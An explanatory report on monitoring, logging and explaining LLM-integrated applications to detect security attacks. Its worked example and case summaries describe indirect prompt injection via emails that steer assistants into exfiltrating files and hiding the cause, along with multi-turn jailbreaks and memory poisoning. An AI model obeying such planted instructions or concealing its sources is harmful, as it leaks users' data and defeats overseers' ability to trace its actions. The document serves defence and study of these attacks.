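# Explainability and observability of LLM-integrated systems for controlling security risks

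## Parts of an LLM-integrated application and the terms used to observe it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. An LLM-integrated application is software that calls an LLM and acts on its output, such as a customer-service system that looks up orders or a coding tool that edits files. Observability is the degree to which someone can work out what happened inside the application from the records it produces. Explainability is the degree to which someone can establish why the model produced a given output or action. Both matter for security because an attacker can sometimes steer an application just by placing text where the model will read it, and the resulting actions may look like ordinary work.

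For example, an LLM office assistant might be able to read an employee's mail, search the company's files and send mail on her behalf. A message arrives from a supplier with a normal note about delivery dates and a hidden instruction to forward an invoice file to an outside address. The employee then asks the assistant to summarize her mail.

The case is invented, but similar emails are in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, another security company, observed on October 22, 2026. The senders posed as a cybersecurity firm, billed financial controllers for around $88,000, and added hidden text for any email agent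 that might process the message.

### One request in eight stages

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a request into eight stages. At Stage 1, an employee types a prompt asking for a summary of this morning's supplier mail.

Stage 2 is tool discovery. A tool is a function that the application can run. The assistant has three, which read mail, search files and send mail. The application collects the tools' names and descriptions so that the model can choose among them. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format for connecting models to tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP has become the de facto standard for communication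 among AI services. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

At Stage 3, the application makes a model API call, in which it sends a request to the model service and gets a response. The context is the text the model receives for that call. Here it consists of the developer's standing system instructions, the tool descriptions and the employee's prompt. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the application has to supply the context with every call.

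Zhang and colleagues treat retrieval and memory as a side stage, labelled 3*. Retrieval means searching a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adding them to the context. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. For example, the assistant might retrieve the list of current suppliers and recall that this employee likes short summaries.

The model's response at Stage 4 is a plan to use a tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself and can only emit a tool call, a request for the application to run a particular function with particular arguments. Here, the request is to read all mail since eight o'clock. At Stage 5 the application runs the function and gets back five messages, including the supplier's.

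Zhang and colleagues note that execution can loop among Stages 3, 3*, 4 and 5, and that real systems may have only some of the stages. The example goes wrong in this loop. The application makes a second model call, whose context now includes the five emails, and the model responds with a tool call to search the company's files for the invoice. The application runs the search and makes a third model call. The model responds with a tool call to email the outside address with the file attached, and the application sends the email.

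The remaining stages proceed normally. The application assembles a final prompt from the material it has gathered (Stage 6), the model returns a summary of five messages (Stage 7), and the application delivers it to the employee (Stage 8). The summary is accurate and does not mention the invoice.

The assistant is an agent because the model chose each successive tool call in pursuit of a goal. If a programmer had fixed the sequence in advance (read the mail, summarise it, stop), the assistant would still be an LLM-integrated application, but the hidden instruction could not have triggered a file search or an outgoing email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five foreign partner agencies, describes agentic systems as an LLM together with tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It notes that each component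 gives an attacker another route into the system.

### Prompt injection and guardrails

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because the system instructions, the employee's prompt and the supplier's email all reach the model as text in the same context. Developers can mark which part is which, and model makers train their models to give some parts priority, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model will always do so.

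Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could plant instructions in data an application was likely to retrieve, whereas early discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection, on Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems, and argued that LLM-integrated applications blur the line between data and instructions. The supplier's email enters through a tool's output at Stage 5. If the company kept its mail in a searchable document store, the same email could enter through retrieval at Stage 3*, and an investigator would have to look for it there.

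Researchers have carried out this kind of attack against commercial products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases that began with an email. In EchoLeak, a message to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot caused the assistant to retrieve other data from the organisation and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it, and reported no known exploitation against customers. In ShadowLeak, a message in a Gmail inbox directed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive mail and send it to an attacker's web address.

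*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated email assistant that closely resembles the one here. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. To win, an email had to reach the model's context, get past the defences and trigger the mail-sending tool with the right arguments; at the hardest level it also had to send out a figure from another message. The organisers later had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful patterns. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since replaced both, and ten in 500 is only 2 per cent, but that rate is enough for an attacker who can send emails at almost no cost.

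A guardrail is a filter or rule that checks an input, output or action and can block it. The office assistant might have a classifier that scans incoming mail for text resembling instructions, and a rule that holds any attachment bound for a new outside address until the employee approves it. Each guardrail checks one point in the workflow, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues want the whole system monitored.

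### Logs, spans and traces

Suppose the company learns a week later that the invoice file has leaked. Its ordinary web log has a line for the second model call, in which the model received the supplier's email. The line gives a time, an address, a duration of 1.2 seconds and the status code 200, which means success. An engineer can tell from this line that the model service answered and how quickly, but not whether the email was harmful, because a harmless email could have produced an identical line.

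Every component worked normally. The mail server delivered a message, the model service returned a well-formed response, the search found a file the employee was allowed to open, and the mail system sent an email. The attack was in the text that passed between these components, which this kind of web log does not keep. The analysis of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak describes the same problem in real cases, where every component could appear legitimate in isolation. ShadowLeak was even harder for the company to spot because the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the theft could be missing from both the user's browser and the company's own computer records.

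The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for emitting richer records, defines logs, spans and traces. A log is a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A span records one unit of work, with its timing and descriptive attributes. A trace joins spans into the path of one request from start to finish. For the office assistant, one trace would cover everything from the employee's prompt to the delivered summary, with a span for each model call and each tool call.

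However, a span can contain as little information as a log line. The primer's sample attributes include status code 200, for example. The table shows how a plain log and a fuller trace might record four steps of the attack, with invented timings.

| Step | Plain log entry | Span that also holds content |
|---|---|---|
| Second model call | Status 200, 1.2 s | Five emails in the context, one with an instruction to forward an invoice; the response requests a file search |
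| File search | Status 200, 0.3 s | The search term and the name of the file found |
| Third model call | Status 200, 0.9 s | The search result, now in the context; the response requests an email to an outside address |
| Sending the email | Status 200, 0.2 s | Recipient, message text and attachment |

*LLM observability* (Pozo Ramos) defines the practice much as the right-hand column does, as collecting and correlating data across prompts, intermediate steps, tool calls, retrieval and outputs. Correlating the data matters as much as collecting it, because an investigator with four complete but unconnected records would have to guess which model call led to which email.

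Some records fall between the two columns. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool call sent over the web carries its method and the tool's name in the request's headers, the short labelled fields before the main content. A company gateway can therefore log that the assistant used its mail-sending tool without opening the message body. An investigator who knew that the employee had asked only for a summary would find that entry odd. The recipient and the attachment are arguments, which MCP requests carry in the body.

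An audit log is a protected record of who or what took which action. Organisations keep it for later investigation, whereas engineers often use traces for debugging and discard them early. For MCP systems, the NSA recommends logging every tool and model invocation with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also found that many implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data.

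Even a correct audit log can be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted party tricked into misusing its authority. The payments are made under the agent's own identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and the attack is detected late. The office assistant would leave a similar entry, since it sent an invoice file on behalf of an employee in accounts, which it may do every day.

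### Monitoring, observability and explainability

These three words overlap in everyday use, and it helps to tie each to a question.

Monitoring means continuously checking records for known or suspicious patterns to detect whether something is wrong. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever the assistant sends an attachment to an address it has never used before. This rule would probably have caught the invoice, but also many harmless messages to new clients.

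Investigating an alert depends on observability. The web log alone shows only that the assistant was active at 9:14, whereas a full trace lets the investigator read the supplier's email as the model received it, then follow the file search and the outgoing message.

Why it happened is the hardest of the three questions, and it belongs to explainability. The trace shows that the supplier's email was in the context before the model requested the file search. This suggests, but does not prove, that the email was the cause. Perhaps the assistant's memory held an old note from the employee asking it to send invoices to an outside accountant. To decide between the two, the investigator needs context attribution, estimating which parts of the context caused the output. The investigator could start by repeating the call without the email and checking whether the model still requests the file.

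OpenTelemetry takes a broader view of observability, counting "Why is this happening?" among the questions it helps to answer. That is reasonable for conventional software, since an engineer with the code and the inputs can often trace an error to the line of code that produced it. With an LLM, even a complete record of inputs and outputs does not show which part of the input led to the output.

### Attacks on applications and attackers' own use of LLMs

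The invoice theft is an attack on an application that contains an LLM. The attacker has no account with the assistant and never logs in to any system. He sends an email, and the company's own software carries out the rest of the attack.

Attackers also use LLM services as tools. A fraudster with an ordinary account might ask a model to write convincing phishing messages and then send them to people who have never used an LLM. The harmful request comes from the customer, not from content injected into the context. Zhang and colleagues list such misuse as the last of their fourteen threat categories. Their examples include phishing content, illegal instructions and deepfake narratives.

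Different parties hold the evidence for the two risks. The provider runs the model service, and the deployer builds or operates an application that uses it. The deployer is best placed to investigate the invoice case because it has the mailbox, the tool results and the file permissions, and can find out whether the outside address belongs to a genuine business partner. The provider handles the text of the model calls but has little way to judge whether forwarding that invoice was normal. When a fraudster uses his own account, the provider has the prompts and the account history, while the victims have only the phishing email they received.

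Some cases fall on both sides of this division. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user of a company's travel assistant asks for a phishing email, supposedly for a security test. The assistant refuses several times, and the user gradually steers it towards malicious content. The attacker is using an LLM for his own ends, but through someone else's application, and the deployer's logs may be the only place where the refused requests appear next to the user's name.

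## Why layered defences need to see model context and API calls

A company could try to protect its office assistant by adding guardrails, choosing a better-trained model and paying people to attack the system before launch. Zhang and colleagues argue that it would still need to monitor the whole workflow while the assistant is in use. Their position paper describes a detailed monitoring scheme but reports no experiment, so the argument depends on how sound its premises are.

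### The case for monitoring the whole workflow

Software engineers generally accept that no substantial system is free of defects, and Zhang and colleagues think LLMs make this problem worse. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a conventional component meets its specification, but they can't get a comparable guarantee for a model whose behaviour varies from run to run. Operators should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and prepare for them.

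David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a more specific reason to expect this. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the piece in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending commands and user input to the database separately. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

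Zhang and colleagues' next premise is that even a guardrail that examines a sequence of actions misses how the stages of the workflow affect one another. In the invoice theft, every step could have passed its own check. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a test of this weakness, using tools whose descriptions presented a harmful action, such as reading a system password file, as a normal setup step. Filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, reduced attack success by only 15.3 per cent for GPT-4o, and attack success rose for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's explanation is that the filters screened for explicit malice, while the harmful actions looked like valid tool operations. Both models are now old, but this explanation has little to do with their age.

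Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, has a different limit. Zhang and colleagues say it is episodic and covers only the attacks that testers think of. Their description fits common practice, but red teaming can go further. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system at Uber that includes a program for generating new attack variants, trying them in a sandbox and passing the successful ones to the detector. Even so, sandbox tests can't include the content a system will receive after deployment, such as next month's email from a supplier.

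The last premise is that alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its makers intend, will never be perfect. Few people would dispute this. The attacks on GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 10 of 500 attempts, are a small example.

Together the premises make it very likely that some attacks will get past every preventive measure. They don't show that monitoring will catch those attacks, since monitoring software has defects too. But monitoring can compare stages, for example by checking an outgoing email against the employee's original request. How to do this well is unsettled. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, lists continuous monitoring after deployment among three unresolved challenges.

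### The analogy with endpoint detection and response

Zhang and colleagues base their model on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that companies install on laptops and servers (endpoints) to record which programs start, which files they change and which network connections they open. EDR can catch unknown malware by its behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives two classic signs: a document editor starts a command shell, or one process injects code into another.

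Zhang and colleagues propose a response process for LLM applications in which analysts rank alerts by severity, trace each incident back through the workflow to its cause, and contain it by disabling an API, rolling back a model or filtering queries. The analogy with endpoint detection and response (EDR) is helpful because EDR also assumes that prevention sometimes fails.

Monitoring behaviour works less well for spotting signs of an attack. A document editor that starts a command shell is suspicious because it has no obvious reason to do so, but a coding agent runs commands routinely. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that on a developer's workstation, behaviour alone can't distinguish an AI agent from ordinary software. Distinguishing a hijacked agent from one working normally is presumably harder.

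Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking system. The agent instead reads the user's SSH keys, which are login credentials, and makes a web request. EDR can record the file access and the connection but not the user's prompt, which is the context an analyst needs to tell that the agent has departed from its task. Uber's sensor therefore reads the session files that coding tools store on each laptop and reconstructs the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the installed tools. Over ten months, the system grew to cover more than 7,200 machines and process over 10,000 sessions a day.

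Li and colleagues decided against using a network gateway to intercept Uber's model API calls and tool calls, partly because it would miss some of the surrounding context. They say gateways could detect attacks well only if the agent software sent the original prompt with each tool call. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* treats the model's context as a security boundary and advises companies to regard everything that enters it as untrusted.

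EDR also needs an endpoint. An agent that runs in a provider's cloud may never touch the company's machines, in which case the customer can examine only what the provider exposes. In ShadowLeak, the stolen mail left from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the researchers succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests.

Recovery also differs, because the maker of conventional software can often patch the flaw after an intrusion. For LLM applications, Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining, revising instructions and cleaning prompts or responses, but if David C is right, these measures only make the next injection less likely to work.

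### How much three layers let through

Suppose a company has three layers of defence and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, so that one layer's failure on a given attack makes another's no more likely, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Out of 10,000 malicious emails, ten would succeed.

Now suppose all three layers miss the same 500 emails, or 5 per cent, perhaps because the wording is unusually natural. Each layer still misses 1,000 in total, so it also misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3 per cent. If those misses are independent, the chance that all three layers miss any given one of the 9,500 is 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.00015. That adds one or two emails, so about 501 succeed.

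In general, if each layer misses a share *m* of attacks and all of them miss the same share *s*, the share that gets past three layers is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))³

The first term doesn't shrink however many layers the company adds. Each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks in both examples, yet fifty times as many attacks succeed in the second. To detect this difference, the company would have to run the same attacks against all three layers and count the ones that every layer missed. Testing each layer separately would not reveal it.

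If the fourth layer were a new text classifier with the same blind spot but otherwise perfect, it would still let 500 emails through. A crude rule about recipients that catches half of all attacks, whatever their wording, would let through about 250, which makes it a much better addition than the classifier even though it is a much worse detector.

Defence layers that read the same text are likely to miss the same attacks. A mail classifier, a second LLM acting as judge and the assistant's safety training all respond to wording, so one well-phrased email may get past all of them. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, warns that an injected instruction can manipulate the judge too. It proposes still using LLMs for some security decisions, but giving the judge only narrow, structured facts, such as a proposed change to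 the agent's plan, and keeping raw outside text away from it.

The source of a text and the arguments of a tool call are evidence that doesn't depend on how the text is worded. An attacker who poses as a supplier can keep rewording the hidden instruction in an email, but the email still comes from outside the company and the invoice still has to go to an address the attacker controls. These checks aren't fully independent, because an attacker who takes over a real supplier's mailbox makes the source look right as well.

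Uber's measurements give this some support. Its detector could look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policies. When Li and colleagues removed the source code, the share of test attacks the detector caught fell from 67 to 57 per cent. Removing the policies made almost no difference, which they explain by saying that most of the test attacks were recognisable without them. So extra evidence helps only with attacks that the detector can't already identify confidently from the evidence it has.

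The favourable figure of 0.1 per cent is an average over a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each of 1,000 variants has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot assistant had several layers of defence when the security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public sources, without reproducing the attack. Aim Security had a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. The attack worked if the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the attacker's email, even without clicking anything.

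The table lists the three main layers. The last column is an inference from the attack's path, since the case study contains no logs.

| Layer | What it checked | Why the attack got past it | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Wording of incoming text | The email read like a business request to a person | The email and its outside sender, as retrieved into the context |
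| Link redaction | Links in the assistant's answer | The filter did not recognise the link's format | The model's answer before filtering, with the full link |
| Content security policy | Domains from which the chat window could load images | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address | The full request, including its final destination |

These layers failed even though they examined different things, because the researchers found a separate way around each one. Using layers that examine different evidence makes an attacker's work harder, but someone who can study them one at a time may still get past them all.

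The attack could be recognised only by combining the records in the last column, which showed that an outside email had entered the context and that internal data had soon afterwards appeared in a web address bound for an outside server. Each record alone could have been routine, because companies receive outside email constantly, an answer may properly contain internal data, and chat windows load images. An investigator or an automated check would therefore need all three records, linked by a common trace.

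The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave the user no sign that the email had caused the problem. A record that relied on the model to report its own sources would also have left the email out, so the application itself has to record what it puts into the context. Reddy and Gujral advise keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing requests, with privacy protections.

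Microsoft would have held most of this evidence. A customer's network log might have shown only a request to a Microsoft Teams address, which is ordinary office traffic.

EchoLeak complicates the simple argument for monitoring. Testing uncovered it, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation, so there is no known theft against which to judge the logs. Reddy and Gujral also assessed, in theory, which defences would stop the no-click theft. They concluded that monitoring outgoing data would not stop it, but strictly limiting where the chat window could send requests would.

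### Alarms that come too late

Even a complete record of a data theft does not recover the data. Uber's system found hundreds of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that employees had inadvertently shared outside the company through their coding agents. Outsiders had often already received them by the time the alerts appeared. The system also raised more alerts than staff could review by hand, and analysts judged 49 per cent of those they reviewed to be false positives. The sensor collects data once an hour, so an attacker might have most of an hour before analysis begins.

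Detection can show a company what to block. Uber used its findings to build a filter that scans each prompt for strings resembling credentials and can stop the prompt before it reaches the coding agent. Of the 212 different strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. But this kind of blocking comes after the first losses, and credentials are unusually easy to recognise. Li and colleagues say that simple pattern checks fail against attacks that can be recognised only by understanding what a tool does and why the agent is using it.

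David C also replies that an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection, so failed tool calls and API calls may reveal the attack early. But an attacker who can buy a subscription to the same product can make those mistakes in their own account and send the target only the finished email.

Where possible, it is better to run the check before the action. The assistant could hold an attachment bound for a new address while a monitor compares the message with the employee's request. A monitor that can hold an action is a guardrail, though one with a view of more than one stage. Uber's detector averaged 18.5 seconds per task in its main benchmark, or 2.3 seconds when a quick first check was enough. Few people would mind that delay for an unusual attachment, but it would be annoying before every file the assistant opened. Zhang and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine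 traffic and LLM analysis only for risky or ambiguous cases.

### Restricting the application by design

If an assistant that reads outside mail cannot send files to new addresses, the hidden instruction in the supplier's email accomplishes nothing, whether or not anyone is monitoring. This is a more serious challenge to Zhang and colleagues, because it suggests that monitoring may not deserve to be the first priority.

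David C puts design ahead of monitoring, which comes last among his four steps. He wants deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input, to limit what the system can do. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. For monitoring, he suggests logging tool use, API calls and possibly the model's full input and output. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

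Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built and tested a design of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. It works in four steps:

1. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. The labels follow the data. Once untrusted text enters the context, whatever the model produces from that context counts as untrusted too.
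3. To keep the context clean, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. A second model with no tools can read a variable and, for example, summarise it.
4. Before any tool call runs, ordinary code checks its labels against a policy and blocks forbidden combinations.

In the office assistant, the second model would summarise the supplier's email and the planning model would pass on the summary without reading it. If the planning model did read the email, the policy would block it from sending a file to an outside address.

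Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. Using GPT-4o, a basic agent fell for 152 injections. FIDES with its policy checks fell for none, and with the checks switched off it fell for 21. The protection had a price, which shows in the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
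|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and current models are far more capable than o1. But a better model won't help with many of the banking tasks, because they require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

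The zero also depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use. Xiang and colleagues add that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, so the benchmark can make rigid designs look more practical than they are.

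Later results are mixed. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo for another constrained design, even when the attacker adapted to the defence, but the experimenters supplied ideal policies for each task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, two published systems that control what an agent may do, across five models. Neither adaptation detectably reduced attack success compared with no defence. The Progent version also cut useful work by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the testers measured it. Because these were adaptations, the results don't refute the original systems, but they suggest that a sound design can lose its protection when adapted to a different kind of agent.

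FIDES carries its labels through the whole workflow, so Zhang and colleagues' objection that guardrails are local doesn't apply to it, even though they count policy enforcement as a guardrail. For irreversible actions, such as sending a file or making a payment, restricting first seems justified, because a correct policy stops the act and an alarm may not. But FIDES can block the email only because it has a record of which text entered the context, where that text came from, and which tool call the model requested, so restriction by design needs the same access to context and calls as monitoring.

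FIDES also doesn't stop every attack, so monitoring has to find the rest. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could still make the second model return an empty summary. No data leaks and no policy is broken, but the employee never learns that a delivery date has changed. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against the poisoned descriptions in *When the Manual Lies*. Some decisions also can't be made by a fixed rule. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds advice online to install a software package. The package looks relevant to the task but may be malicious, and checking the agent's permissions isn't enough to tell whether it is.

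## Choosing what to record, and what current tools record by default

A company that wants to monitor its office assistant could turn on whatever logging the software offers and find out after an incident whether that was enough. It could instead list the attacks it worries about and work out what evidence would distinguish each one from ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues do this for all fourteen of their threat categories.

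For each category, they list the routes an attacker could use, the workflow stages where each route appears, and the evidence to log there. Three categories concern text that misleads the model: prompt injection, inputs disguised to evade filters, and manipulation over several turns. Four concern leaks of sensitive data, of one session's data into another, of training data, or of the model itself. Three more are changes to the running system: poisoned live data, a poisoned model, and gradual drift. The rest are denial of service, watermark removal, misinformation, and misuse.

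Different threats leave very different kinds of evidence. Signs of denial of service appear in request sizes, token counts and the number of tool calls per prompt, which an operator can collect without reading what users typed. Signs of model poisoning appear in checksums of model files and logs of who changed them, which a company that accesses its model through an API doesn't have. Detecting the four threats discussed below mostly requires content, identities or both. The mapping has no test results behind it, so it is more useful as a checklist of what to record than as a set of ready-made alarms.

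### Evidence of prompt injection

To detect injected text in the user's own prompt, Zhang and colleagues would log the raw text and look for suspicious phrases, or for punctuation that imitates the end of the context.

They call for more detail about retrieved documents: each document's ID or web address, search rank, source, author, date of last change, and text, plus a hash of each passage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so it changes if the text does.

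After an attack, an investigator can use the document ID to find every other session that read the same document. The hash shows whether the stored document has changed since the model read it, which matters because an attacker with access to a public page could edit it and later change it back. An investigator with only the hash would know that the page had changed but not what the earlier version contained.

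The proposed evidence for tool output includes the format of the data. If a field that should hold yes or no contains a paragraph, something is wrong. This check is of little use for the office assistant, because the body of an email is free text of any length. A classifier that looks for instructions in data also has trouble with email, since a genuine supplier may well write "please send the signed invoice by Friday". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones.

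They also want to log where in the prompt the outside text sits, arguing that models are more likely to follow text near the end. This seems like a weak alarm for an agent, because each new tool result normally goes at the end of the context, so every email the assistant opens would trigger it. Position is more useful afterwards, for working out which text led to which action.

### Evidence of manipulation over several turns

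An attacker can also steer a model toward harmful output gradually, through a series of prompts that each look less harmful than the whole sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a user proposes a fiction game, asks how a character in the story would break into a system, and then asks for working code.

The simplest evidence is a safety score for each turn, with an identifier that links the turns of a conversation. A steady decline in the score is the warning sign. Zhang and colleagues would also log which earlier turns remain in the context, because many applications summarise or drop old turns to save tokens. A summary can still contain an instruction from the second turn after the original message has been removed. A log of only the new prompts would not show this, so the application has to record the context it sent with each call. To avoid storing the same text repeatedly, it can save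 each message once and keep an ordered list of message IDs for every call.

An attack that uses an agent's memory can take place over days. The paper describes a medical agent with a false record planted in its long-term memory by an attacker. When a clinician later asks for a dosage, the agent reasons correctly from the false record and gives a dangerous answer. As evidence, the paper proposes logging every write to memory, with the entry's key, its author and a hash of its value, and listing the entries used for each response.

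The office assistant also needs a field in each memory entry for the ID of the trace in which the entry was written. Suppose an email on Monday causes the assistant to save a note that invoices go to an outside accountant, and the theft happens on Friday. Friday's trace contains the note but not the email. With the ID, the investigator can find Monday's trace and the email in it.

Most companies cannot collect some of the evidence on the list. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking how the model's internal representations drift from a safe baseline, but a deployer that calls a closed model through an API receives only text and some metadata. They recognise the general problem and ask cloud providers to offer controlled access to such signals.

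### Evidence of misused tools

A small error does more damage when a tool has too much power. For example, an agent that only needs to read customer records may also have a function that deletes them, and one injected sentence can be enough to make the agent call it.

The first thing to record is the arguments of each tool call. If a payment tool usually handles amounts below $1,000, a request for $100,000 is unusual, but a log of tool names alone would not show it. For the office assistant, the revealing arguments are the recipient and the attachment.

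Zhang and colleagues want to detect when a person with few privileges starts a highly privileged action through the agent. This requires each record to identify both the person the agent was working for and the credential the tool ran under. If the log holds only the agent's own account, every action looks equally authorised, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the purchasing agent.

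The last is approval. The paper proposes counting how often high-impact actions run without an explicit approval marker, and timing how soon people reverse them. But a marker alone doesn't show what the person thought they were approving. An employee who clicked "approve" under the words "reply to supplier" did not knowingly approve an attachment. The record should therefore include who approved, when, and what the approval screen showed. It should also include refusals, because a series of refused requests may be an attacker's failed attempts.

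### Evidence of leaks between sessions

Data can pass from one user to another without any malicious text. In the paper's example, two users ask an assistant "What is my recent project status?" To save time, the application caches its answers and looks them up by the wording of the question alone, so the second user gets the first user's answer.

To catch this, the application can log each cached item's owner and recipient. If the two differ and the item wasn't meant to be shared, there is a leak. This is the most clear-cut check for any of the four threats, because ordinary code can compare two identifiers without interpreting any text. The cache itself must be recorded, because an application that answers from it may make no model API call, and a trace of model calls alone would then contain nothing.

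Retries are another source of leaks. A failed job may restart on a server that still holds data from someone else's session, so Zhang and colleagues suggest logging which server handled each step and when it cleared its temporary data. They also suggest planting canary tokens, which are unique made-up strings, in one customer's context and searching other customers' outputs for them. Fragments of a prompt can also remain in the memory of a graphics processor that several customers share, and only the organisation running the model can log this.

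### A sample trace of the invoice theft

The table below applies these requirements to the invoice theft. All the values are invented.

| Step | Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Trace and conversation IDs | Trace 7f3a, conversation 0914 |
| | User | Employee 4471, accounts |
| | Prompt | Summarise this morning's supplier mail |
| First model call | Model requested and model that answered | Same name and version |
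| | Tools offered | Read mail, search files, send mail, with a hash of each description |
| | Memory entries used | One: prefers short summaries |
| | Response | Request to read mail since 08:00 |
| Reading mail | Result | Five emails, each with an ID, sender, text and hash |
| | Source of email 4 | Outside sender, arrived 08:52 |
| Second model call, 1.2 s | Context, in order | System instructions, tool descriptions, memory entry, prompt, emails 1 to 5 |
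| | Position of email 4 | Tokens 4,900 to 5,310 of 6,140 |
| | Response | Request to search files for the invoice |
| File search, 0.3 s | Arguments and result | Search term; one file, with its ID and sensitivity label |
| Third model call, 0.9 s | Response | Request to email the file to an outside address |
| Sending the email, 0.2 s | Arguments | Recipient, message text, attachment ID |
| | Identities | For employee 4471, using the assistant's mail credential |
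| | Approval | None requested |
| | Guardrail results | Text classifier passed email 4; no rule on recipients |
| Final model call | Response | Summary of five emails, with no mention of the invoice |

An investigator would probably start with the outgoing email, near the bottom, and search the earlier context for the recipient's address. The address appears only in email 4, which is good evidence that it came from there. The memory row also rules out the innocent explanation, an old note from the employee about an outside accountant, because the only memory entry in use was about the length of summaries. The investigator can then use the hash of email 4 to look for the same message in every other employee's traces.

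Without the memory row, the company could not rule out the innocent explanation. If the trace lacked the text of email 4 and the attacker's message was no longer in the mailbox, the company could not tell what the instruction was. The approval and guardrail rows show the company which control to add, though they don't help explain the attack.

Even this trace covers only what the application records about its own activity. If a tool starts another program, tracking that program requires separate recording in the operating system's kernel.

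### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a record. Without them, one library might call a field "model" and another "engine", and a monitoring rule written for the first would fail on the second. The conventions for generative AI use field names that begin with `gen_ai`.

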